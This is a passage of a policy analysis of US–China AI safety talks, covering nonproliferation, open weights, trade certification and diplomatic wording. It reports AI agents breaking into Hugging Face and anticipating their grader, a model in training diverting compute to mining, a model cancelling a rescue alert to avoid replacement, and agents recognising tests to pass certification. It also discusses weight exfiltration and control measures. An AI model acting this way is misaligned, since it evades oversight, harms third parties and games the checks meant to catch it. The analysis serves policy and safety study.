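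Governments can share information about threats. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses a language model to automate break-ins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The FBI traced the campaigns back to at least August and listed targets from hospitals to semiconductor firms. It could send such a warning to Beijing, but a detailed one would reveal what American investigators can see, and some of the state-aligned hackers might be Chinese.

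Neither government is well equipped to check that companies are doing any of this. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the annual budget of the main American AI testing agency at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the most skilled experts work at research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's best models. Each government would largely have to rely on what its companies tell it, and ask the other government to rely on that too.

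### The precedent of Resolution 1540

Washington and Beijing have agreed to a text of this kind before. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to having supplied nuclear technology to other countries. On 28 April of that year the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, and both the United States and China voted for it. The resolution concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. It required every state to:

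- refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons;
- adopt and enforce laws that prohibit those attempts;
- account for and guard related materials, and control their export and their movement across borders.

The UN Security Council acted under the chapter of the Charter that lets it bind all members, including those that had no say in the drafting. It set up a committee and called on states to report to that committee within six months.

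The resolution was easy for the Council's five permanent members to accept because it did not require them to give up any of their own weapons. The American drafters also dropped a reference to intercepting shipments after China objected. Still, a country with no law against a private citizen making nerve gas had to adopt one. Blaming outsiders can evidently lead to binding obligations, although each government could decide for itself which laws and controls were "appropriate" and "effective".

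The precedent fits AI less well on the question of who may hold the dangerous technology. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba would all meet that definition when they build a model for their own customers. Bessent plainly did not mean that frontier models must be kept from the companies that make them, so an AI version of the resolution would have to specify which private parties may hold a powerful model. That begins to look like a licensing system, and Trump has rejected much weaker regulation.

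### The case for nonproliferation, and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for treating advanced AI as a proliferation problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that an AI system with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would let a small group do damage that once only a state could do. Governments deter one another by threatening retaliation, but terrorists may not care about retaliation, so governments must keep the capability away from them, as they have tried to do with enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Rivals can cooperate on this while they compete, since an engineered virus would spread across borders.

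Under their proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them. Companies would guard their model weights and the research behind them. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who have a legitimate need for risky abilities.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued against this approach a month later in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Her main point is that the first model to reach a given capability may need an enormous data center, but engineers soon learn to match it with far less computing power. A government that wanted to keep the capability out of everyone's hands would have to control smaller and smaller computers, and eventually ordinary ones. Toner would rather use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread to strengthen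 society's defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce. They add that a world in which a handful of companies control powerful AI is fragile, because one leak or failure at any of them would do so much harm.

Toner's objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a protocol that covers only the newest models, because a delay is useful if people take advantage of it. The Treasury tried to do this in its work with the banks in May, which would have been of little use if every criminal had already had a copy of Mythos.

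### Open weights

Third parties can get a model without stealing it if the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot screen the people who download it, see what they ask it, or cut off their access. Users can retrain the model to undo its refusals. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer cannot recall the copies.

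Several of China's leading developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release models this way. Under a strict reading of Bessent's sentence, the American companies that already keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons would have to change little, while Chinese companies would have to give up one of their main ways of winning users abroad. Such a reading would also contradict official Chinese policy. The government's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), an action plan for global AI governance, calls for an international open-source community and the open sharing of basic resources.

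Washington does not consistently oppose open weights either. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, partly in the hope that the rest of the world would build on them.

Defenders of open weights say that outside scientists can study the models, and that a small company or a poor country can run one without depending on a foreign supplier. They can also point out that a Chinese open-source model helped contain the Hugging Face break-in. Critics reply that none of this helps if one release gives every terrorist group the expertise of a competent virologist. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a compromise in which how openly a developer could release a model would depend on how safe it had proved to be and how credible the threats of misuse were. The disagreement would then be about which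 tests to use and who runs them.

Beijing may be moving toward limits on open weights for its own reasons. Framework 2.0 acknowledges the risks of open weights and proposes a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, though Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying. According to Delo, the Chinese government has since sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. A joint text could call on both countries to withhold the weights of any model that exceeds an agreed level of danger. It would have to apply to American models too, or the Chinese side would probably see it as another trap.

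### When the attacker is a state or the tool is Chinese

In October 2026 hackers took over internet-connected controllers for refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets and the public blood bank. They started defrost cycles that did not stop, and the food spoiled. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, has opened an investigation into a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*. She cited the hackers' use of Persian and of internet addresses inside Iran. Iran's foreign minister rejected the accusation. Guancha's *美財長發癫* (2026) reports that he joked that France cannot even manage its refrigerators.

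If the prosecutor is right, the hackers worked for the Iranian government, so a text about "non-state actors" would not cover them. A text about "third parties" would, because Iran is neither China nor the United States. But Chinese diplomats would find that version harder to sign, because Beijing has close relations with Iran.

"That was a Chinese model," Bessent said of the refrigerator attacks on 12 November, in a speech reported by The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He added that Chinese models were dangerous because they had no guardrails. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* points out that he did not say which model he meant, and International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that nobody had independently substantiated the claim.

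On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent said that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, which have spread around the world (Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). Taken literally, this is wrong. Hackers used Claude for the espionage campaign of 2025, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It is plausible that attackers like models nobody can switch off and that Chinese companies publish many of the good ones. But that argument is about open weights, and it would also apply to an American open-weight model.

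China could not share his remedy either. According to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026), he said in the same interview that the best protection against abuse by foreign actors was for American laboratories to keep their substantial lead.

Chinese replies were angry. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes a Chinese professor who complained that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. Science and Technology Daily's *污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (2026) called the accusation a baseless smear two weeks after Bessent first made it. Earlier, on 8 October, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about cyberattacks using Chinese AI. She said that China fights hacking under the law but opposes spreading false information for political purposes.

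Wording that blames an outsider is easy for both governments to accept only as long as the outsider belongs to neither side. Once an American official says that a criminal's tool is Chinese, Chinese officials have to defend their industry. Bessent could make that charge and still support the dialogue, which he went on praising throughout November. But SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) shows that he had been threatening Chinese AI companies since July, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a protocol on non-state actors would become grounds for the sanctions.

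### The outages of November 2026

Many people also suspected an attacker when important American computer systems failed one after another in mid-November. Microsoft's email stopped working, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the country, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency's classified network all had failures within days.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said this was neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated action by a state, the Los Angeles Times reported. Companies and agencies mostly blamed software bugs, faulty updates and maintenance. The aviation agency pointed to a newly installed router, but four days after the shutdown the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear.

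AI comes into most of the explanations indirectly. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a report that bank executives and National Security Agency sources told Congress their organizations were rushing out repairs to protect themselves against hackers with AI, and that the volume of repairs overwhelmed old systems. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) summarizes a similar account from The Guardian. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 percent certain that there had been no cyberattack. He also repeated a rather vague theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs had been rewriting code faster than older systems could handle, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy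 scholar at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out.

If the account given to Congress is correct, fear of third parties caused more damage that week than any third party did. This also complicates Toner's advice, because strengthening defenses in a hurry has its own risks. A protocol on non-state actors would have helped little, and perhaps would have added to the pressure to install repairs quickly.

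### Thieves, and models that copy themselves

AI companies' safety policies generally treat risks from outsiders separately from risks from misaligned models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines misuse as threat actors using the dangerous capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" to cause harm, where "exfiltrated" means copied out without permission. It covers misalignment separately. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy on METR's website, likewise lists cyberattacks and weapons separately from loss of control.

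Security against thieves can also hinder a misaligned model. To run beyond its developer's reach, a model would have to copy its weights out of the company's computers, as a thief would. Weights are large files, so the company can slow the copying by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, and somebody might well notice. The limit works in the same way against a burglar, a bribed engineer and the model itself. Anthropic announced controls of this type in May 2025.

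Other defenses work less well against a model because they assume that the attacker starts outside the company's systems, and the model is already inside. The company's machines have to load its weights to run it, and a coding agent may hold the same passwords as the engineer it works for. The company may even have asked it to write or check the security software. Its position is closest to that of a disloyal employee, so the useful measures are those that companies take against employees, such as narrow permissions, a second person's approval for sensitive steps, and logs that the agent cannot edit. A company that plans only for terrorists might not adopt these measures.

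The ROME case is the best real-world evidence for the overlap. Alibaba's firewall, built to stop outsiders, caught a model misbehaving, but it did not change the training that had taught the model to behave that way.

A developer that publishes its weights loses this protection altogether. Pan and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave two open-weight models agent tools and told them to replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reports that one model produced a separate working copy in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. The experiment shows that copying was already technically easy for models much weaker than today's. It does not show that a model would try to escape without being told to, or that it could get past security measures, because the researchers ordered the replication and the weights were accessible.

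A misaligned model may also not need to leave the company's computers. As an internal deployment that nobody outside sees, it could falsify test results, sabotage research or attack others from there. Commands to a distant server use very little data, so a data transfer limit that delays the theft of a terabyte by eleven days would hardly slow an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### The test cases

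The espionage campaign fits this wording less well than it seems to if Anthropic is right that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They would then be neither non-state actors nor a third party, since China is one of the two governments that would have to accept the wording. The wording might still be useful to Washington. If Beijing denied any connection with the hackers, they would be ordinary criminals by its own account, and American officials could ask for help in catching them, though they might not get it. Guarding the model weights would not have stopped the hackers, because they used Claude as customers.

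No outsider obtained OpenAI's models before the break-in at Hugging Face, and screening users would have found only OpenAI's own staff. Limits on dangerous capabilities might have reduced the damage, but OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the hacking evaluation. Governments need tests like this one to learn what a criminal could do with a model, so a protocol on non-state actors might lead to more of them. Without rules for containing the agents being tested, the protocol could make a similar break-in more likely.

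On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorized scope when nobody was trying to misuse it. Testers worried about criminals might have held the model back because of how much it could help with a cyberattack, but they would have had no particular reason to check whether it stayed within scope without such misuse.

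The wording does not cover ROME either. A protocol on non-state actors would have given Alibaba's developers no reason to keep investigating once they stopped suspecting an intruder.

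## Safety as a condition for adoption and trade

A hospital buying an AI system to read scans wants some assurance that it will not overlook tumors. The hospital's regulator wants the same assurance, and a trade ministry may also have a say if the system comes from abroad. If any of them distrusts the product, the maker loses the sale. An official can therefore present safety as good for business by saying that people will only adopt AI they can trust, without mentioning terrorists or machines that nobody can stop.

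The argument is useful in Washington as a reply to Trump's objection that regulation would give China an advantage. If customers want well-tested products, testing helps American companies compete. Bessent said in May that the government's job was to get "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

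Buyers do not always insist on proof of safety, however. Bessent himself says that Chinese models have no guardrails and have spread around the world. If he is right, many customers have preferred a model they could download to one with better protections. Safety helps sales only when buyers care about it and can tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

### The Friedman and Mundie proposal

In September 2025 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman used the trade argument to call for close cooperation between the United States and China. He had developed the argument with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman expects AI to end up in watches, toasters and pacemakers, always connected and collecting data. Every product would then raise the problem TikTok did in 2020, when Trump demanded that its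 Chinese parent company sell the app because Beijing might obtain its users' data.

Friedman asks readers to imagine that the world's best artificial hip is Chinese and contains Chinese AI that learns how its owner moves. He would not have it implanted unless the United States and China had agreed on ethical rules for such devices. Without an agreement, he writes, China will soon dare to buy only soybeans from the United States, and Americans only soy sauce from China.

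Mundie's remedy is a "trust adjudicator", a layer of software inside every AI-enabled system that the two countries build. It would check each action before the system carried it out, whether a person or the machine had chosen it. The adjudicator would be an AI, because Mundie thinks people are too slow to supervise AI. It would first apply written law, since every major economy forbids theft, fraud and murder. Where no law applied, it would apply widely shared moral principles such as honesty and fairness. Mundie and colleagues have trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it rudimentary moral reasoning. He calls the experiment small but promising, but Friedman gives no measurements.

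Washington and Beijing would set up three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear arms control. They would then announce a "zone of trusted AI", and any country that wanted to trade with them or connect to their AI systems would have to comply.

Friedman writes openly about misalignment. He warns that a lawn-mowing robot might decide on its own to tear up the neighbor's lawn, and he describes an experiment in which more than half of the leading AI models tested canceled a rescue alert for an executive who was about to replace them. But an official could drop both examples and keep his trade argument, since a trade minister who thinks scheming machines are nonsense can still worry about losing exports.

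Washington and Beijing would find the adjudicator much harder to accept than the argument for it. Each government would have to let a component its rival had helped design control what pacemakers and power grids may do, which raises the same problem as TikTok on a larger scale. The two countries' laws also differ a good deal beyond theft and murder. Friedman proposes that AI follow the rules of its host country, so an American device in Shanghai would have to enforce Chinese limits on political speech.

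Using an AI to judge other AIs is also technically difficult, because the judge could be misaligned too, or the systems it judges could learn what it misses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trying to work out what their grader would check.

By January 2026 the proposal had become part of a Stanford initiative on trust in AI, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026). Xiao (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, had responded to an earlier Friedman column that called for "common trust standards". But the public accounts of the 2026 talks describe nothing like an adjudicator. In a later New York Times column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Friedman and Mundie put more weight on cyberattacks, which brings their case closer to Bessent's concern about misuse.

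### What Beijing and Washington already say

Chinese officials have paired growth with safety for years. In their Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, they asked countries to emphasize development and security equally, and the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that China's AI+ framework of 2025 calls AI "a powerful engine of economic development", but that China has gone further than the United States in regulating AI, including public-facing chatbots. Wording that ties safety to adoption also suits Beijing's policy of spreading AI through factories and online services.

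*Anquan* includes the security of the Communist Party, so a Chinese test of a chatbot may well check what it writes about politics. An American company would not want that in a shared test.

By 2025 the word "safety" had become a political liability in Washington. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, although the plan has sections on model evaluation, control and interpretability (understanding what happens inside models). LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the discussion of interpretability and the focus on setting standards through CAISI.

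The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents standards mainly as something to win. In his foreword, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits.

In February 2026, CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents to promote public confidence, "trusted adoption" and American leadership in international standards bodies, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In May, it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

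Each government can say that trust helps growth without changing its policy. They are less likely to agree on whose standard people should trust. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in China. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, presents a September statement by Group of 20 ministers as the start of an American response. China also agreed to the statement, which suggests that it was fairly mild. If the competition for members continues, each side may come to use "trusted" to mean little more than that its own side made the technology.

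### Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026

Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two countries to share their methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

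This promises very little. An American official could explain how CAISI tests a model, and a Chinese official could explain how his own agency does it, without either country changing a test or delaying a release. Still, it goes further than Bessent's remarks in May, which covered only keeping models away from non-state actors. Pre-release testers can look at how a model behaves when nobody is misusing it, though Bessent did not specify whether they should.

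He discussed trade, including tariff cuts and farm purchases, as a separate subject in the same speech. But in September the Chinese Commerce Ministry listed the arrangement for an AI dialogue among ten outcomes of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026). Neither government has made market access depend on a safety test.

### From a shared test to market access

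Suppose that a company in Shenzhen wants to sell AI-driven warehouse robots in Ohio. A trade rule based on safety could work like this:

1. **Shared test.** Experts from both countries agree on a set of tasks, the conditions for running them and a pass mark. For instance, the robot has to stop when a worker tells it to, even in the middle of a job.
2. **Certificate.** An approved laboratory in China runs the test and certifies that version of the robot's software.
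3. **Mutual recognition.** The American regulator accepts the Chinese certificate without repeating the test, and the Chinese regulator does the same for American robots.
4. **Market access.** Certified robots can go on sale in both countries, perhaps at a lower tariff, and uncertified ones cannot.

The United States and the European Union already accept each other's laboratory tests for telecommunications equipment under a 1998 agreement. Each side keeps its own rules, so a European laboratory tests products bound for the American market against American rules. A similar arrangement would suit Washington and Beijing better than a single standard because neither would have to adopt the other's idea of safety. For example, an American laboratory could check a chatbot against Chinese speech rules for the Chinese market only.

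Washington and Beijing also have some experience negotiating technical standards. In 2004, China committed in a joint trade commission to revise WAPI, its own encryption standard for wireless networks, after taking comments from Chinese and foreign companies, according to a list of commitments from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). This suggests that trade officials can sometimes deal with sensitive technologies such as wireless encryption.

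AI would be harder to certify than a router. Developers change their models often, and a buyer may learn little about a new version from the certificate for the old one. Each country's regulator would also have to trust a laboratory that answers to the other's government. The Krach Institute, which promotes "trusted technology", wants any such standard to be open and independently assessable so that large companies cannot define trust for themselves. That seems right for the rules, but if the laboratory publishes the test tasks, developers can train their models to pass them.

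### The Board of Trade and the bargaining over chips

The new US–China Board of Trade is poorly suited to such a scheme because high technology is outside its remit. Trump and Xi created the Board in May 2026 to manage trade "across non-sensitive goods", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The US Trade Representative defines these as goods that raise few if any problems for national security, economic security or supply chains, according to Allen, Galvez and colleagues (2026) in *A Rare Opportunity*. Evenett (2026), in *The Missing Deliverable*, reports that Bessent gave fireworks and very low-end consumer products as examples.

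The Board's first results fit that description. In September the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Ziady reports in *US and China agree to cut tariffs* that the American list covers 77 items, including curtains, electric shavers and inflatable balls. The Board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group was due to meet soon afterwards. Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the arrangement leaves AI, advanced semiconductors and export controls "outside the room".

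The Board's main tool, adjusting tariffs, is also poorly suited to frontier models. It applies to goods that customs officers can identify by code, and Allen and colleagues note that American officials have usually insisted on physical, verifiable descriptions. A frontier model used over the internet never goes through customs, so a tariff cut would not benefit it.

But the American list does include toys, and a toy can contain a chatbot. If negotiators wanted to try out a shared test, a talking doll would be a sensible first product, because parents in both countries would want to know what it might tell a child and it has little military use. They could add other products later. The USCBC (2026), a business council for American companies that trade with China, has already asked for a way to re-evaluate which goods count as sensitive as technology changes. A scheme that began with dolls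 would take a long time to reach frontier models, and might never do so.

If the Board or a similar body took up frontier AI, Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. A safety certificate would give the Chinese side a new argument, that a Chinese company whose model is safe enough for American hospitals should be allowed to buy American chips. An American official could accurately reply that the controls exist to slow China's military and preserve the American lead, and have nothing to do with product safety, but that reply would confirm the Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals come with an effort to hold China back.

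American officials seem unlikely to trade chips for safety tests. Bessent told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, warned before the September summit against giving up leverage on technology for "tactical stability". A negotiator who offered the trade would face that criticism at home.

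Linking safety to trade has the advantage of penalizing companies that skip the test, because they lose customers, whereas they lose nothing by ignoring a communiqué. But the link also exposes safety work to every other trade dispute. In November Beijing threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions, and suspending an exchange on testing would be a countermeasure that does Beijing little harm.

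### How a rare fault passes a test

Even without a dispute over chips, a certificate could give buyers more confidence than the test justifies. For example, a hypothetical coding agent might have a 1 in 10,000 chance, on each task, of deleting the record of its own actions. If a laboratory gives the agent 1,000 tasks and certifies it only if it never does this, the agent still has about a 90 percent chance of passing (0.9999^1,000).

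Now suppose the agent recognizes four in five tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 200 of the 1,000 tasks can reveal the fault, and its chance of passing rises to about 98 percent. After release, customers give it ten million real tasks, and it deletes its records about 1,000 times.

The laboratory could run more tests, but recognition would make this expensive:

| Number of test tasks | Chance of passing if the agent recognizes no tests | Chance of passing if it recognizes four in five |
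|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 82% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 55% |
| 150,000 | almost 0% | 5% |

To cut the chance of wrongly certifying the agent to 5 percent, the laboratory would need 30,000 tasks in the simpler case and 150,000 if the agent recognizes most tests. If it recognized every test, no number would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs at random. A real fault might appear only in a situation the testers had not thought of, in which case more tasks of the same kind would not help.

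Buyers of ordinary products accept a low failure rate. One fault in 10,000 might be excellent for a robot that stacks boxes. Loss of control is different because it may take only one failure. If an agent gets out of its developer's systems and keeps running elsewhere, the 9,999 tasks it did properly do little to make up for that.

### Models that recognize a test

The figure of four in five is invented, but researchers have measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. This measures whether a model can tell when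 asked, but a model in the middle of a job might not consider whether it is being tested.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters for a certificate only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such behavior, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

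A regulator might have certified o3 on that result. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, o3 took covert actions less often if the reasoning showed more awareness of being tested, and more often if it showed less. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The tests were artificial and o3 is now an old model, so the percentages do not apply to current systems.

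Newer models have made the problem worse for testers. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had tested an early version and found that its outputs very often mentioned being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A conscientious laboratory in a certification scheme would sometimes have to withhold its assessment too, even if a company and perhaps a trade ministry were waiting for the certificate.

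Mutual recognition of safety certificates could spread a mistake from one country to the other. When two countries test a model separately, the second may notice what the first missed, but if the second accepts the first's certificate instead, a model that deceived one laboratory enters both markets.

### What nobody buys or sells

Better tests would still apply only to products on the market. Developers use their strongest models internally to write code and do research, sometimes for months before release, and a model without customers does not need a certificate. It could sabotage a safety experiment or hide a copy of itself before any trade official had heard of it. This gap is serious because the model may also be the most capable one in existence.

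Buyers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a coding agent that doesn't damage the bank's own software. It has much less reason to pay extra for one that never attacks other people's servers, unless the victims can sue the bank or the press reports the attack. Hugging Face, for example, was not the customer whose confidence OpenAI risked losing through a faulty product.

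Governments already protect third parties in other kinds of trade. They limit car exhaust and aircraft noise, although drivers and airlines would not pay for all of that protection voluntarily. A regulator could likewise refuse to certify an AI agent that attacks third parties. But customer confidence would not justify that refusal, so she would have to argue that AI can endanger people who never chose to use it. That argument brings back part of the discussion the wording was supposed to avoid.

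### Widening the tests

A supporter of the trade approach can reply that all these gaps come from testing too late and too narrowly, and that both the timing and the scope can change. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements already let it assess models after deployment as well as before release, and that developers may give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can then see what a model is capable of without its usual refusals.

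Laboratories could also make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work, with the customers' permission. They could look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. After certification, the developer could monitor real use and report failures, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate. In the example above, the 1,000 deleted records would give an alert developer many chances to find the fault, but only after it had begun to harm customers.

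The best way to regulate internal deployment would be to certify the developer as well as the product. Drug regulators inspect factories because testing a few pills does not show whether a company makes them properly every day. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to certify a product unless its maker tests and monitors the models it uses internally. A company that wanted to sell its products would then have a reason to be careful with models it never intends to sell.

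Widening the wording to cover inspections of AI companies, not just tests of their products, would make it much stronger but also much harder to accept politically. Neither government would let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies. Under mutual recognition, each could inspect its own companies, but the other would have to trust the results. American companies would complain about the burden, and Bessent has warned that large laboratories might use regulation to stifle competition. A small developer could probably afford a product test more easily than an inspection of its whole operation. So negotiators who chose this wording because it was easy to accept may not want to widen it.

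### The test cases

GPT-6.1 Astra is the case that best fits this wording. A buyer would care whether a model stays within its authorized scope, because an agent that exceeds it can do expensive damage to its owner. If the practices Bessent wants to exchange included a test for this, other companies might copy it. But a developer can still use a model internally after shelving its public release, and a rule about market access would not prevent that.

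The hackers in the espionage campaign used Claude when it was already on the market. A test before release could have included users who lie about working for a cybersecurity firm, and might have shown how easily that lie worked on Claude. Ordinary buyers would have had little reason to demand that test, because the product did what its users wanted and the organizations they attacked had not chosen it.

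The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have gone unnoticed under a rule for products, because the main model was not for sale. Even a test of OpenAI's public products might have been reassuring, because the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make such behavior much rarer. Only a rule that covered the developer's own use and testing of models would have applied.

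ROME was not yet a product either. It was still in training when it diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. A customer would object to paying for that computing power, and a buyer's test might have looked for such waste if Alibaba had put the agent on sale. But the developers had already found the problem through their own firewall.

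## "Unintended behavior" and other narrow technical language

Engineers use the neutral phrase "unintended behavior" for what ROME did in training and what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The phrase suggests a fault that a competent person can find and fix, like a sticking brake. Using it accuses nobody, since the makers did not mean their product to fail.

That makes the term easy for American officials to use. They can admit that an AI system has shown unintended behavior without conceding that the AI race is dangerous or that Congress should step in, just as a carmaker can recall a model without many people demanding that the country stop building cars.

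Narrow technical language gives Chinese officials a topic that does not involve chips or require limits on development. In June, China Daily (2026) quoted a scholar named Teng, who listed model safety testing among the shared risks to which the two countries could confine their cooperation. "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection," he said. An official in Beijing could repeat that argument to colleagues who suspect another American trap.

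### From the draft agenda to Bessent's speeches

Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering regular talks on AI. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists the proposed subjects as unexpected behavior in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* gives nearly the same list. Both outlets were relaying the Journal's article, which relied on unnamed sources, so neither independently confirms the list.

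Bessent was leading the American preparations, and China had involved its vice finance minister, Liao Min. The phrase "unintended behavior" suits finance officials because they can hand the problem to engineers without forming an opinion about why it arose. Private experts could be blunter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in late April whose participants focused on loss of control and used that term.

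Officials then stopped mentioning misbehaving models in public. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the official Chinese announcement in May gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, while Bessent said it aimed to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The topic returned in September, before the Washington summit, when Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including unruly behavior by agents as well as cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened between May and September, may explain the change, though Bessent is not reported to have given a reason.

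His speech of 10 November was vaguer. The remarks quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, mention "best practices" for testing models but not unruly agents.

### The sentence both governments accepted at Bletchley

Both governments had already accepted a text that mentions alignment. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China and the United States among them. The declaration names two possible sources of serious danger in the most advanced models: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

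The "or" is useful because it keeps problems of control apart from misuse, so a government cannot claim that the sentence is only about criminals. But the drafters softened almost everything that follows:

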